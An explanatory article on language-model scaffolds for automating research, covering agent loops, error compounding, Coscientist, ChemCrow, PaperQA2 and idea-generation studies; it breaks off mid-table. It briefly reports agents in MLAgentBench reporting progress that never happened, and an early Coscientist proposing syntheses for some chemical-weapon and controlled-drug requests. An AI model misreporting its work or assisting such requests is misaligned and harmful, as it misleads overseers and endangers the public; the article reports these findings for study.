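# Automating research with language models: how the scaffolds work and what they have achieved

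## What it means to automate research with language models

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are its best-known use. On its own, a model can answer a question about an experiment but cannot run one. Since about 2021, researchers have written programs that call a model many times, give it tools such as a search engine or a command line, and feed the output of one call into the next, so that parts of a research project proceed without a person. Automating research here means giving such a program some of the work needed to get from a question to a checked answer. The program's builders must decide how many of the steps to fix in advance, how many to leave to the model, and who or what checks the result.

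### The stages of a project

There is no agreed way to divide research into stages. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) count eight in *AI for Auto-Research*, from generating an idea to making posters and slides about the finished paper. For a machine-learning experiment, it is more convenient to end at review and make planning and analysis separate stages, which also gives eight.

Suppose a student is training an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into classes, and a fifth of the training pictures have the wrong label. The student suspects that skipping the pictures on which the classifier's error is largest would help, since many of those will be mislabelled.

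| Stage | What the student does | Artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Literature | Looks for earlier methods of coping with wrong labels | Notes on a dozen papers |
| Idea | Narrows the hunch: skipping the worst fifth of each batch raises accuracy | A one-paragraph hypothesis |
| Plan | Picks a public set of pictures, a baseline (ordinary training, nothing skipped), five repeats of each, and the result that would sink the idea | A plan |
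| Code | Writes a training program with a switch for the skipping rule | A script |
| Experiment | Runs the script ten times | Logs |
| Analysis | Compares the gap between the methods with the spread between repeats | A results table and a plot |
| Writing | Explains the question, method and result | A draft |
| Review | Gives the draft to a colleague, who asks what happens when half the labels are wrong | A review |

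An artifact is a file produced in one stage for use in the next. The stages don't strictly follow the order in the table. The student goes back to the plan because of the colleague's question, and Kong and colleagues treat such returns as a normal part of research.

Suppose a bug in the script makes the skipping rule also apply when the script measures accuracy on the test pictures. The hardest test pictures drop out of the count, and accuracy goes up. The logs contain the inflated number, the table averages it correctly, and the draft describes the table well, so nobody who reads only the draft can find the fault. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) separates criticism from verification for roughly this reason. A critic can notice that a claim looks unsupported, but someone has to check the code or the data to establish whether the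 experiment ran properly. Keeping those artifacts makes the check much easier.

### Instances, scaffolds and the basic loop

A language-model instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and working text. Two instances of the same model can have different instructions, for example one to write code and the other to criticise it. Neither has access to the other's text unless the scaffold passes it across. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the program around the instances that controls what input each one receives, which tools it may use and what happens to its output.

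A module is a part of a scaffold with one job, a defined input and a defined output. A module that turns a plan into a script contains one or more instances of a language model, but one that runs the script and collects the logs doesn't need a model. An evaluator is a program that scores a candidate solution without human judgment, for example by counting how many held-out images a trained classifier labels correctly. Many research questions have no evaluator, which makes them hard to automate.

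An agent is an instance that acts in a loop:

```
text = instructions + task
repeat at most 50 times:
    action = model(text)
    if action is "finish": return the answer
    result = run(action)      # a command, a search, a file to read
    text = text + action + result
```

The model only writes text. If that text is a request to run the training script, the scaffold runs it and adds the output, including any error messages, to the working text, so the model can respond to them in the next call. The loop needs the limit of 50 because nothing else guarantees that it ends.

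*Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the word "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process. It uses "workflow" for systems in which the model calls follow a path that a programmer set in advance. A scaffold can combine the two by fixing the order of the stages but using an agent for the coding stage. The general coding agents of 2025 and 2026 let the model choose most of the path.

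### Four ways of joining modules

```
fixed line              plan -> code -> experiment -> analysis
loop with a checker     code -> check -> back to code if the check fails
parallel, then select   idea A, idea B, idea C -> selector -> idea B
director and workers    director -> workers -> director -> more workers
```

Anthropic describes all four under slightly different names. In a fixed line, each module works on the artifact produced by the previous one, and the programmer can add a gate between modules to check automatically that the work is still on track. A line suits tasks that split into the same steps every time. But if the experiment shows that the plan was bad, a pure line cannot return to the planning step.

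In a loop with a checker, one module produces something and another checks it, and these steps repeat until the work passes or the attempts run out. For the student's script, the checker could be a test that feeds in a hundred labelled pictures and confirms that all hundred are included in the accuracy count, which would have caught the mistake. The checker could also be a second instance of the model that reads the script and comments on it. This takes less effort to set up but is much less certain to catch the mistake.

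Running several attempts in parallel helps only if the scaffold can then pick the right one. Voting can work very well when answers are short enough to match exactly. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a scaffold that solved a 20-disk puzzle, which took over a million steps, without an error by sampling several short answers at every step and taking a vote. Ten proposals for a research project will hardly ever match, so an evaluator, a person, or another model instance has to choose among them.

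In some systems, one model instance acts as a director. It reads the goal, splits it into jobs, writes instructions for worker instances and decides what to do with the results. This suits work whose parts nobody can list in advance, but information can get lost at each handover. Beneventano and colleagues find that dividing the labour helps where the division follows a real bottleneck, and that extra agents elsewhere mostly add conflicting assumptions. The number of agents in a system is therefore a poor guide to what it can do.

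### How errors add up along a line

Let each of the eight stages succeed 90% of the time, and let one failure spoil the project. The chance that all eight succeed is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43.$$

Longer sequences of steps are much less likely to succeed. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies the same formula to steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and calculates that a sequence of 100 succeeds 36.6% of the time and a sequence of 1,000 succeeds 0.004% of the time.

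Now add a check after every stage that catches 80% of failures and allows one retry. A stage ends well if it works the first time, or if it fails, the check notices, and the retry works:

$$0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.972, \qquad 0.972^8 \approx 0.80.$$

So the same model finishes the line about 80% of the time, even though it is no better at any single stage. Each stage still fails 2.8% of the time, with 2 points from errors that the check missed and 0.8 points from failed retries. A second checked retry would raise the completion rate to about 84%. A check that catches 95% of failures, with the single retry, would raise it to about 89%.

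The calculation makes two optimistic assumptions: that failures are independent and that the check never raises a false alarm. The plain product doesn't need the first assumption if each 90% is the chance that a step succeeds given that every earlier step did. But multiplying success rates measured separately for each step may give the wrong overall figure, because one misread constraint can cause every later step that depends on it to fail. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) therefore treats the product as an aid to intuition and notes that the true figure could be higher or lower. The retry calculation still relies on independence, and the same model with the same instructions may well repeat its mistake. If a retry works only half the time, the overall success rate falls from 80% to 61%.

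False alarms also lower the success rate. If the check also rejects a fifth of sound outputs and the scaffold accepts whatever the retry produces, the line succeeds about 69% of the time. A model that notices an error may still fail to fix it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) cites earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who found that models correcting themselves without outside feedback made a noticeable share of their answers worse.

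The placement of checks also matters. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted false facts at the first stage of a chain of model instances. With one check at the end, 58.4% of the false facts survived, hardly fewer than with no check at all. With the same checking tool at each handover, 16.2% survived. A wrong number is easy to look up at first, but it then becomes part of a calculation, a sentence, and finally a conclusion that an editor instance has approved. The share of false facts that the check missed rose from 24.6% at the first handover to 89.3% at the last. A lookup can settle errors like these. The slip in the student's script is harder to catch, though it too is easiest to find in the script.

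A related argument considers time instead of stages. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord gave up the idea in 2026, concluding that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates across many tasks cannot show that either. Even if each task has its own constant risk, the average risk across a mixture of easy and hard tasks falls over time, because agents fail the hard tasks early and the remaining tasks are mostly easy. It is still unknown whether an agent's risk of failure falls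 during a single task.

### How much a person hands over

With assistance, a person runs the project and asks a model for help with parts of it, such as finding papers, explaining an error message or improving a paragraph. With delegation of one stage, the person might, for example, give the model a plan, get back a script and ten logs, and inspect them before going on. In an unattended run, the person supplies a topic and gets back a finished paper, as with The AI Scientist, a scaffold from 2024.

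Surveys have turned such distinctions into numbered levels, but their scales differ. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has five levels, from L0 (people do everything) to L4 (the system completes the whole process itself), and puts The AI Scientist at L2. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) rates the same system L4 on its own scale. In *AutoResearch AI*, a long pipeline does not raise a system's level if people must routinely judge whether its results are valid. That seems the sounder rule, since a scaffold can reach the last stage with a worthless paper. Of the runnable systems catalogued in *Autonomous Research Agents*, all but three disclose at least one point at which a person steps in.

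A single autonomy grade can obscure differences between stages of research, because a scaffold may run experiments unattended for days and still depend on a person for the research question. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, link levels of autonomy to the separate stages. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, adds that autonomy and quality are different measurements, because a fully autonomous system may produce trivial or incorrect work and a more limited one may make an important discovery.

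### Narrower and older kinds of automation

AlphaFold, the best-known AI system in science, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, and its public database covers more than 200 million proteins. People chose the problem and the training data, and decided how to measure success. AlphaFold does this one task very well, but it has no step for choosing the next question or designing an experiment.

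Automated tuning is narrower still, because a search program just tries many values for a model's settings, such as how large a correction to make after each training example, and keeps those that score best. Optimising a function that someone else has specified belongs at level 1 on King's scale of autonomy, which runs from 0 to 5.

Attempts to automate discovery are much older than language models. DENDRAL, which a Stanford team developed in the 1960s and 1970s, inferred molecular structures from laboratory measurements by combining chemists' rules with a search through candidates. BACON rediscovered forms of known scientific laws in tables of numbers by looking for ratios, products and differences that stay constant. Douglas Lenat's AM and EURISKO generated new concepts and conjectures.

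In 1986, Don Swanson used published papers to form the hypothesis that fish oil affects Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder. Some papers linked fish oil to blood viscosity and others linked blood viscosity to Raynaud's, but none linked fish oil to Raynaud's directly.

The robot scientist Adam went further than any of these because it could do its own laboratory work. Adam stored competing hypotheses about yeast genes in formal logic, chose experiments to distinguish between them, carried out the experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King, who led the project, calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way, but acknowledges that it worked only in a narrow and highly structured domain. Its designers had to build the language it used to state hypotheses. A language model can read papers in ordinary English and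 write code for most subjects, so one scaffold can serve many fields, but its hypotheses are much vaguer than Adam's.

### The work outside the paper

The student's eight stages end with a paper, but much of the work at an AI company doesn't lead to one. Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, lists that work in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of about 1,000 occupations. Its entry for computer scientists is too coarse to be useful for tracking, with tasks like "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's list has over sixty tasks in six categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

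Writing up results belongs to the last of these categories. "Run" has three groups of tasks: watching training runs and rescuing those that go wrong, keeping large clusters of machines working, and keeping a model stable while the public uses it. A student with ten short runs does almost none of this work. The categories have changed somewhat since Epoch AI's earlier study, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. In that study, researchers' accounts of their work fell into six areas much closer to the academic pipeline, including creating hypotheses and studying other people's work.

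Each research task on Epoch AI's new list has a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task and a person combines them. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request and a person approves the result. Epoch AI built the list from a literature review and brainstorming and calls the ratings quite subjective, so the list's coverage is more useful than its scores. The list also describes research as people do it now. AI systems that share their findings in other ways may never need to write a summary memo, in which case a low rating on that task would not prevent the rest from being automated.

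## Splitting questions into steps and giving models tools, 2021–2023

The first scaffolds made up for things that the models of the time could not do. A model could work with only a limited amount of text at once, measured in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. In 2022, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 could handle 4,096 tokens, including its own answer, so many research papers did not fit. Models also could not look anything up, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, had training data only up to September 2021. It could not reliably multiply 12,345 by 98,765 either. On long tasks, a small chance of error at each step added up to a large chance of failure. Researchers tried splitting tasks into pieces that a model could manage, and giving the model tools. Much stronger models have since replaced all the ones they used, so their scores are out of date.

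### Splitting a question about a paper

In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI got around the length limit by having a model summarise a book section by section and then summarise the summaries. Ought, a nonprofit research lab, wanted to split up reasoning in the same way. Its approach, which it called factored cognition, divides a hard reasoning task into many small subtasks that can each be done with little knowledge of the rest.

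Part of the motive was safety. If developers reward a model only for its final answers, it may learn to produce answers that look good but are wrong in ways that are hard to measure. If the model works in small steps, a person can inspect each one. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on Elicit, Ought's assistant for reading research papers. One task was to find out whether a clinical trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was.

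Elicit's existing method used a small ranking model to pick the most relevant paragraph, then passed it to text-davinci-002, which gave the right yes-or-no answer for 34 of 48 trials. All 14 errors were on trials that did have a placebo, and each time the ranking model had missed the clearest passage about it. The new method split the question into the steps below, shown with answers from a trial that gave some communities the antibiotic azithromycin and others a placebo.

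| Step | How the scaffold gets the answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. What were the groups? | The model compares paragraphs in pairs to find the most relevant, then answers from those | Azithromycin; placebo |
| 1b. What did each group receive? | The same, once per group | The antibiotic; the same liquid without the drug, in an identical bottle |
| 1c. Does either look like a placebo? | One call, with reasoning before the answer | Yes |
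| 1d. Could participants tell which group they were in? | A follow-up call | Yes |
| 1e. Verdict from the groups | Fixed rule: use 1c, but "unclear" if 1d is yes | Unclear |
| 2a. Does this paragraph show that there was a placebo? | One call for every paragraph | Yes, unclear, ... |
| 2b. Verdict from the paragraphs | Fixed rule: any "no" gives no; failing that, any "yes" gives yes; otherwise no | Yes |
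| 3. Combined verdict | Fixed rule: yes if one verdict is yes and the other does not contradict it | Yes |
| 4. What was the placebo? | Rank the paragraphs again and answer from the best | The liquid from the azithromycin suspension, in an identical bottle |

The split raised the yes-or-no score from 71% to 98%. The number of correct descriptions of the placebo rose from 5 to 13, out of only 20.

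The scaffold kept every intermediate answer, so the developers could see that almost all the improvement came from step 2. In step 1, the answer at 1d looks wrong, since the bottles were identical. Whenever step 1 found a likely placebo, it also concluded that participants might be able to tell, and so ended at "unclear". A few lines of code that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the yes-or-no question, getting only two fewer trials right than the split did. But the keyword program described only 10% of the placebos correctly, so the model calls were still useful for the harder half of the task.

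The developers arrived at such a split through a process called "iterated decomposition". They ran a simple version on papers with known answers, used a viewer called ICE to find the failed step in the record of calls, split or reworded that step, and ran everything again. On another task, assessing how well participants had kept to their treatment, the old method was wrong 64 times out of 135. In 51 of those cases, it reported that the paper didn't mention adherence when it did, and all 51 errors came from the choice of paragraph.

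The repair was a neat one. The scaffold gave text-davinci-002 the question and a paragraph, and measured how probable the model found a fixed reply stating that the answer was not there. For a reply of $t$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the score is

$$s = \exp\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

which is the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. A score near 1 means that the paragraph is probably useless. A low score means that the model would sooner have written something else, most likely an answer. Keeping the low-scoring paragraphs raised the share of relevant paragraphs found from 9% to 76%. With worked examples from an expert added to the instructions, accuracy on the task rose from 53% to 70%. The same method, moved to questions about language-processing papers, went from 38% to 69%.

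Reppert and colleagues attribute most of their gains to better use of long texts. That reason for splitting questions into steps has weakened, because current models can read a whole paper at once. Splitting is still useful for finding the faulty step. But in these experiments a person designed the steps, fixed the faulty ones and had the correct answers, which a researcher with a new question would not have.

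### Alternating reasoning with actions

In Ought's split, a programmer had settled the order of the steps beforehand. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, left that choice to the model. Their scaffold runs the basic agent loop, but has the model write down a thought before each action. For questions about Wikipedia there were three actions: "search" returned the first five sentences of a page, "lookup" found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and "finish" gave the answer. Suppose the question is which magazine started first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*:

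| Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I need the starting year of each magazine | search[Arthur's Magazine] | An American literary periodical, 1844–1846 |
| That one started in 1844; now the other | search[First for Women] | A women's magazine that started in 1989 |
| 1844 is earlier than 1989 | finish[Arthur's Magazine] | |

The thoughts have no effect outside the text, but the model uses them to keep track of what it has found and what is still missing. The model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters, did this with a handful of examples written by people and no special training.

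ReAct's scores were modest given its later influence. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require at least two Wikipedia passages, it got 27.4% right, compared with 25.7% for actions without thoughts and 29.4% for thoughts without actions. On Fever, which tests checking claims against Wikipedia, ReAct scored highest of the three at 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for actions alone and 56.3% for thoughts alone. Yao and colleagues read samples of wrong HotpotQA answers and found invented facts or reasoning in 56% of the failures without actions and in none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% without actions, and ReAct often got stuck repeating the same thought and action. The best HotpotQA result, 35.1%, came from a scaffold that ran ReAct first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, used the most common of 21 answers produced by reasoning alone.

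The gains were larger in interactive tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, ReAct's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems trained on many examples of the game. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributes performance in such tasks to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task itself, and finds that even substituting synonyms in the examples could reduce it. If so, the written thoughts explain less of the gain than was first believed. The criticism does not apply to ReAct's use of outside sources, because a model still has to look up facts that are not in its training data.

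### Coscientist

The next scaffolds used the loop to operate laboratory equipment. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, built Coscientist around a GPT-4 instance called the Planner, which had four commands:

- GOOGLE passed a question to a second model instance, which searched the web, read pages and returned an answer.
- DOCUMENTATION retrieved the relevant sections of equipment manuals.
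- PYTHON ran code in a sealed-off environment and returned the output, including any errors.
- EXPERIMENT sent code to a laboratory robot, or printed the procedure for a person to follow.

The main test was to carry out a Suzuki and a Sonogashira reaction, two standard ways of joining carbon fragments with a palladium catalyst. The Planner looked up the reactions, chose reagents from a plate of stock solutions, calculated volumes and wrote a program for a liquid-handling robot. The robot's heater-shaker was released after GPT-4's training data ended, and the first program got the name of one heater-shaker command wrong. The Planner searched the manual and corrected the program, which then ran. Chemical analysis found the expected product of each reaction.

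People chose the two reactions, supplied suitable ingredients and moved the plates by hand, but Boiko and colleagues report that no person made a decision during the run. In a simpler test, the Planner had to identify three coloured liquids from the light they absorbed, and it needed a hint to think about how colours absorb light. In another, its code ran successfully at a remote-controlled laboratory, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample. Unlike a bad command name, a bubble doesn't produce an error message.

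Coscientist also played a game of improving a reaction's yield. In each of up to 20 rounds, GPT-4 proposed conditions and received the yield from a published table covering every combination. The measure was

$$\text{normalised advantage} = \frac{\text{yield} - \text{average yield}}{\text{maximum yield} - \text{average yield}}.$$

If the average yield is 40% and the best possible is 90%, conditions that give 80% score 0.8, and random choices score 0 on average. GPT-4 improved over the rounds and scored higher than Bayesian optimisation, a standard statistical search method. The tables might have been in its training data, although Boiko and colleagues think its first guesses would then have been better. The game and FunSearch, a program-writing system from the same month, both had automatic scores, but the laboratory runs did not.

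### ChemCrow

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes ChemCrow, which first appeared in 2023 alongside Coscientist. ChemCrow ran a single GPT-4 instance in a ReAct loop with 18 tools. Some provided web search, literature search and Python. Others converted a chemical's name into a machine-readable structure, looked up prices and patents, predicted reactions and planned syntheses. One tool asked the user questions, and another sent procedures to RoboRXN, IBM's robotic chemistry platform, after asking the user for permission.

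ChemCrow took one-sentence requests and produced the insect repellent DEET and three known organocatalysts, small organic molecules that speed up reactions. When the platform rejected a procedure, for example because there was too little solvent, the scaffold passed the error back to the model, which revised the procedure until the platform accepted it. Bran and colleagues concede that someone with the same tools could probably have obtained the same results without the model, though that person would have had to do the work of connecting the tools.

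ChemCrow's more original result involved more human guidance. The system trained a small statistical model on data about chromophores, the light-absorbing molecules that give substances their colour, and used it to suggest one that would absorb most strongly at 369 nanometres. The molecule was new, but its measured absorption peak was at 336 nanometres.

The evaluation of ChemCrow was an early sign that automated reviewers can be unreliable. Four chemists compared its answers on 14 tasks with those of GPT-4 without tools, and strongly preferred ChemCrow's. A second GPT-4 instance, told to grade the answers as a teacher would, preferred the ones written without tools. These were fluent and looked complete but contained chemical errors, and the grader had the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote them.

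As a safety check, ChemCrow automatically compared any molecule that a user asked it to make with lists of chemical weapons and their precursors, and stopped if it found a match. An early version of Coscientist relied largely on the model to refuse such requests. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023), the preprint on that version, reported that the system proposed a synthesis for 4 of 11 requests for controlled drugs or chemical weapons, though nobody carried any of them out.

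According to a later review, *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, most uses of language models in catalysis are still demonstrations on constrained tasks, with expert-selected tools and substantial human oversight.

### Loops without supervision

AutoGPT had no specialist tools and ran with little supervision. Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a video game company, released it on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. The user supplied a name, a role and up to five goals. The program split the goals into subtasks and worked through them using web search and files. It became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

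AutoGPT had trouble finishing tasks. It often repeated a subtask because the record of completing it had dropped out of the model's limited context window. It also built on its own mistakes, with nobody there to correct them. The repetition cost money. At GPT-4's lowest price of $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens, fifty calls with 6,000 input tokens each cost $9, excluding the charge for output. The evidence for these problems comes from users' reports and journalists' trials, which cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

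MLAgentBench, a test from Stanford University, gave an agent a dataset, a task description and some starter code, and let it read and edit files, run programs and inspect the output. The tasks ranged from improving an image classifier to BabyLM, a research challenge about training language models on small amounts of text. A run counted as a success if the final result was at least 10% better than the starter code's. The first version of the paper, *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents* (2023), reported that a GPT-4 agent succeeded almost 90% of the time on well-known older datasets, 10% of the time on some recent competitions on the website Kaggle, and never on BabyLM.

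*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with newer models on 13 tasks. Claude 3 Opus did best, with an average success rate of 37.5%, but its rate again ranged from 100% on old datasets to 0% on recent competitions. The gap suggests that the models were partly drawing on solutions in their training data, though the newer tasks may also have been harder. The models' main weaknesses were long-term planning and hallucination, which here can mean reporting progress that never happened.

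Coding agents can now routinely build a decent classifier from a description and a dataset, and newer tests involve longer projects. *InnovatorBench* (2025) ran a simple ReAct agent with models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4 on 20 tasks in language-model research. The agents took over 11 hours to reach their best results, and they were typically impatient and managed computing resources poorly. *ResearchGym* (2026) tests agents on the full cycle of proposing ideas and trying them out in working research code. The leading models of early 2026 occasionally produced strong results on it.

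## Automating literature search and idea generation, 2023–2025

People chose the papers that Elicit answered questions about and the molecules that Coscientist made. A research project starts earlier, with finding out what others have done and deciding what to try. From 2023, researchers built separate modules for these two stages. Literature search is much easier to test than idea generation, because a reader can check a statement about a paper against the paper, while someone has to try an idea to learn whether it works.

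### Searching, selecting and citing

Models without a search tool invent references. In the *OpenScholar* paper, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer research questions and list its sources. Of the papers it cited, 79% in computer science and 95% in biomedicine did not exist. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the scaffold fetches passages from real papers and the model writes its answer from them. The OpenScholar system, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, does this in five steps.

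1. **Search.** The scaffold has an index of 45 million open-access papers, cut into passages of 250 words. A small model has turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar subjects. The scaffold converts the question in the same way and takes the 100 nearest passages. It adds papers from a keyword search and a web search.
2. **Re-ranking.** The small model never saw the question and the passage together, so nearness is a rough guide. A slower model now reads them as a pair and scores how relevant the passage is. The scaffold keeps at most three passages from any paper, favours highly cited papers, and passes on the best ten.
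3. **Draft.** The main model writes an answer in which each citation points to a passage.
4. **Criticism.** The same model writes up to three comments on its draft, for example that it covers only one type of experiment. If a comment calls for more material, the model writes a new query and the search runs again. It then revises the draft for each comment in turn.
5. **Citation check.** The model looks for claims that need a source and lack one, and adds a citation from the passages.

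Asai and colleagues removed some of these steps one at a time. The table gives scores out of 100 on computer science questions for two main models, GPT-4o and a much smaller 8-billion-parameter model that they had trained for the job. The citation score combines how many claims have proper support with how many citations support their claims.

| Version | GPT-4o: correctness | GPT-4o: citations | Small model: correctness | Small model: citations |
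|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 57.7 | 39.5 | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| No re-ranking | 52.4 | 22.9 | 49.6 | 28.2 |
| No criticism | 55.1 | 31.0 | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| No citation check | 55.6 | 30.6 | 49.3 | 44.0 |

Re-ranking had the largest effect on the citations. The rounds of criticism helped GPT-4o but not the small model. Even the complete system's citation scores were below 50, although Asai and colleagues think the measure is too strict because it ignores citations in neighbouring sentences.

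PaperQA2, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, has similar steps but lets an agent choose their order. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe two other differences in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. After the embedding search, a model reads each of the 30 nearest passages, summarises what it contributes to the question and gives it a score. The model that writes the answer receives only the best summaries. The agent can also move from a relevant paper to the papers it cites and the papers that cite it.

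A version with a fixed order of steps was less accurate than the agent. Skarlinski and colleagues attributed the agent's advantage to its freedom to change keywords after a poor search, although it averaged only 1.26 searches per question. Summarising the passages helped a great deal when GPT-4 Turbo wrote the summaries, but when GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3 wrote them, the answers were worse than with no summaries.

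### The comparisons with experts

FutureHouse tested PaperQA2 on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about obscure findings in recent biology papers. Each answer is in the body of a paper but not its abstract, and ideally appears nowhere else in the literature. FutureHouse compared PaperQA2 with people who had or were working towards a doctorate in biology or a related science. They had about a week to answer, could use any online tool and their institutions' journal subscriptions, and were paid $3 to $12 per question, depending on their performance.

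PaperQA2 answered 66.0% of all the questions correctly and the people answered 67.7%, which is not a significant difference. On the questions that each side chose to answer, PaperQA2 was right 85.2% of the time and the people 73.8%. The word "superhuman" in the paper's title is based partly on this second comparison. PaperQA2 declined to answer 21.9% of the questions. The people's two scores imply that they declined only about 8%, and the payments gave them a reason to guess. Knowing when to decline is still a useful skill in a research assistant.

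Skarlinski and colleagues also had PaperQA2 search 93 biology papers for claims that other papers contradict, and it reported an average of 2.34 per paper. Experts who saw its evidence and reasoning agreed with 70% of a sample of these findings. In a harder test, experts saw the same passages without the reasoning and reached their own verdicts on a mixture of claims. They agreed with the system 60% of the time and with each other 76% of the time. The two tests used different mixtures of claims, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that people are more likely to agree with the model when they read its argument first.

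To evaluate OpenScholar, 12 doctoral students and postdocs wrote answers to 108 questions that each required several papers, taking a little under an hour per answer. Sixteen experts, including all 12 writers, then compared these with the systems' answers, but nobody judged questions they had answered themselves. The experts preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the human answer 70% of the time, compared with 51% for OpenScholar with the small model and 32% for GPT-4o without search.

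OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, which could have impressed the judges. Asai and colleagues therefore shortened 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about the human length, and the judges still preferred them or called a tie in 75% of cases. The judges mostly liked the coverage. However, the human writers had only an hour to research and write each answer, and a model that can read hundreds of passages in that time has an advantage.

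The result is different when the human text is a literature review. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 105 researchers compare anonymous reviews in their own areas, on topics taken from highly cited surveys of AI research. Excluding ties, AI systems beat the human reviews 23.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, the best system overall, was close to the human level at supporting claims with citations (1,537 against 1,566 on a rating scale like the one used in chess) but much further behind at organising a field into sensible categories (1,322 against 1,503). For suggesting gaps and future directions, the best system scored 1,323 and the human reviews 1,522. Newer models have come out since, but AI systems seem to be much better at finding support for a statement than at working out what a field is missing.

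On narrow questions, a general model with web search now does most of what once required a specialised scaffold. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) reports results on a harder form of LitQA2 without answer choices. GPT-5.4 scored 17.6% from memory, 70.3% with web search and 78.9% with the Librarian, a search system for the life sciences. OpenScholar's small model scored 34.1%. Models still have difficulty mostly with material outside the main text. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *LABBench2*, found that models read a figure well when given it, but do much worse when they must first find the right paper and then the figure in it. Models also struggle with supplementary files and specialised databases.

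### ResearchAgent

Idea generation can start from the same papers. *ResearchAgent* (Baek, Jauhar and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4 one influential "core" paper and, from the papers linked to it by citation, those with the most similar abstracts. The model wrote a research problem, then a method for solving it, then an experiment plan.

Papers that cite each other tend to share a vocabulary, so the scaffold also brought in terms from elsewhere. It counted how often pairs of terms appeared together in the titles and abstracts of about 50,000 papers. If the core paper and its neighbours contain the terms $e_1, \dots, e_n$, the scaffold picks outside terms $c$ with the highest value of

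$$P(c)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(e_j \mid c).$$

The first factor gives more weight to common terms, and the others to terms that often appear alongside those already in the papers. This is a statistical version of Swanson's fish-oil method, except that a language model generates an idea from the connection. In one example, the terms included the gene-editing tool CRISPR and a standard collection of fruit-fly strains, and the model proposed a project combining gene editing with genetic variation.

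Fifteen reviewing instances then criticised the proposal, using five criteria each for the problem, the method and the experiment. Originality was one of the criteria for the problem. Baek and colleagues had the model write descriptions of the criteria from a few ideas that researchers had scored. ResearchAgent revised its proposal in response to the reviews and repeated the process. The scores rose at first and levelled off after three rounds.

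GPT-4 also did the automatic scoring. It gave problems generated from the core paper alone an average of 4.20 out of 5, those that also used linked papers 4.35, and those from the complete set of sources 4.52. Replacing the chosen terms with random ones gave 4.41, so about a third of the apparent benefit of the terms came from adding any terms at all. Ten researchers who judged ideas based on their own papers also preferred the complete system. But nobody ran the proposed experiments, and the study compared ResearchAgent only with weaker versions of itself, not with researchers' own ideas.

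### A blind test against researchers' ideas

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research proposals written by people with proposals generated by a language model. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language, wrote one proposal each. The proposals were about ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as reducing bias and improving mathematical reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic with the help of a paper search, but removing near-duplicates left only about 200 per topic. The scaffold expanded these into full proposals and ranked them in a tournament of paired comparisons, a technique that Google's AI co-scientist later used for hypotheses.

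The study compared three groups of 49 proposals: those written by humans, the AI proposals that ranked highest in the tournament, and AI proposals that Si chose by hand. Topics were balanced across the groups, and a model rewrote every proposal in the same format and style. Then 79 researchers, some of whom had also written proposals, scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from. In all, 104 people took part.

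| Average score | Novelty | Feasibility | Excitement | Expected effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
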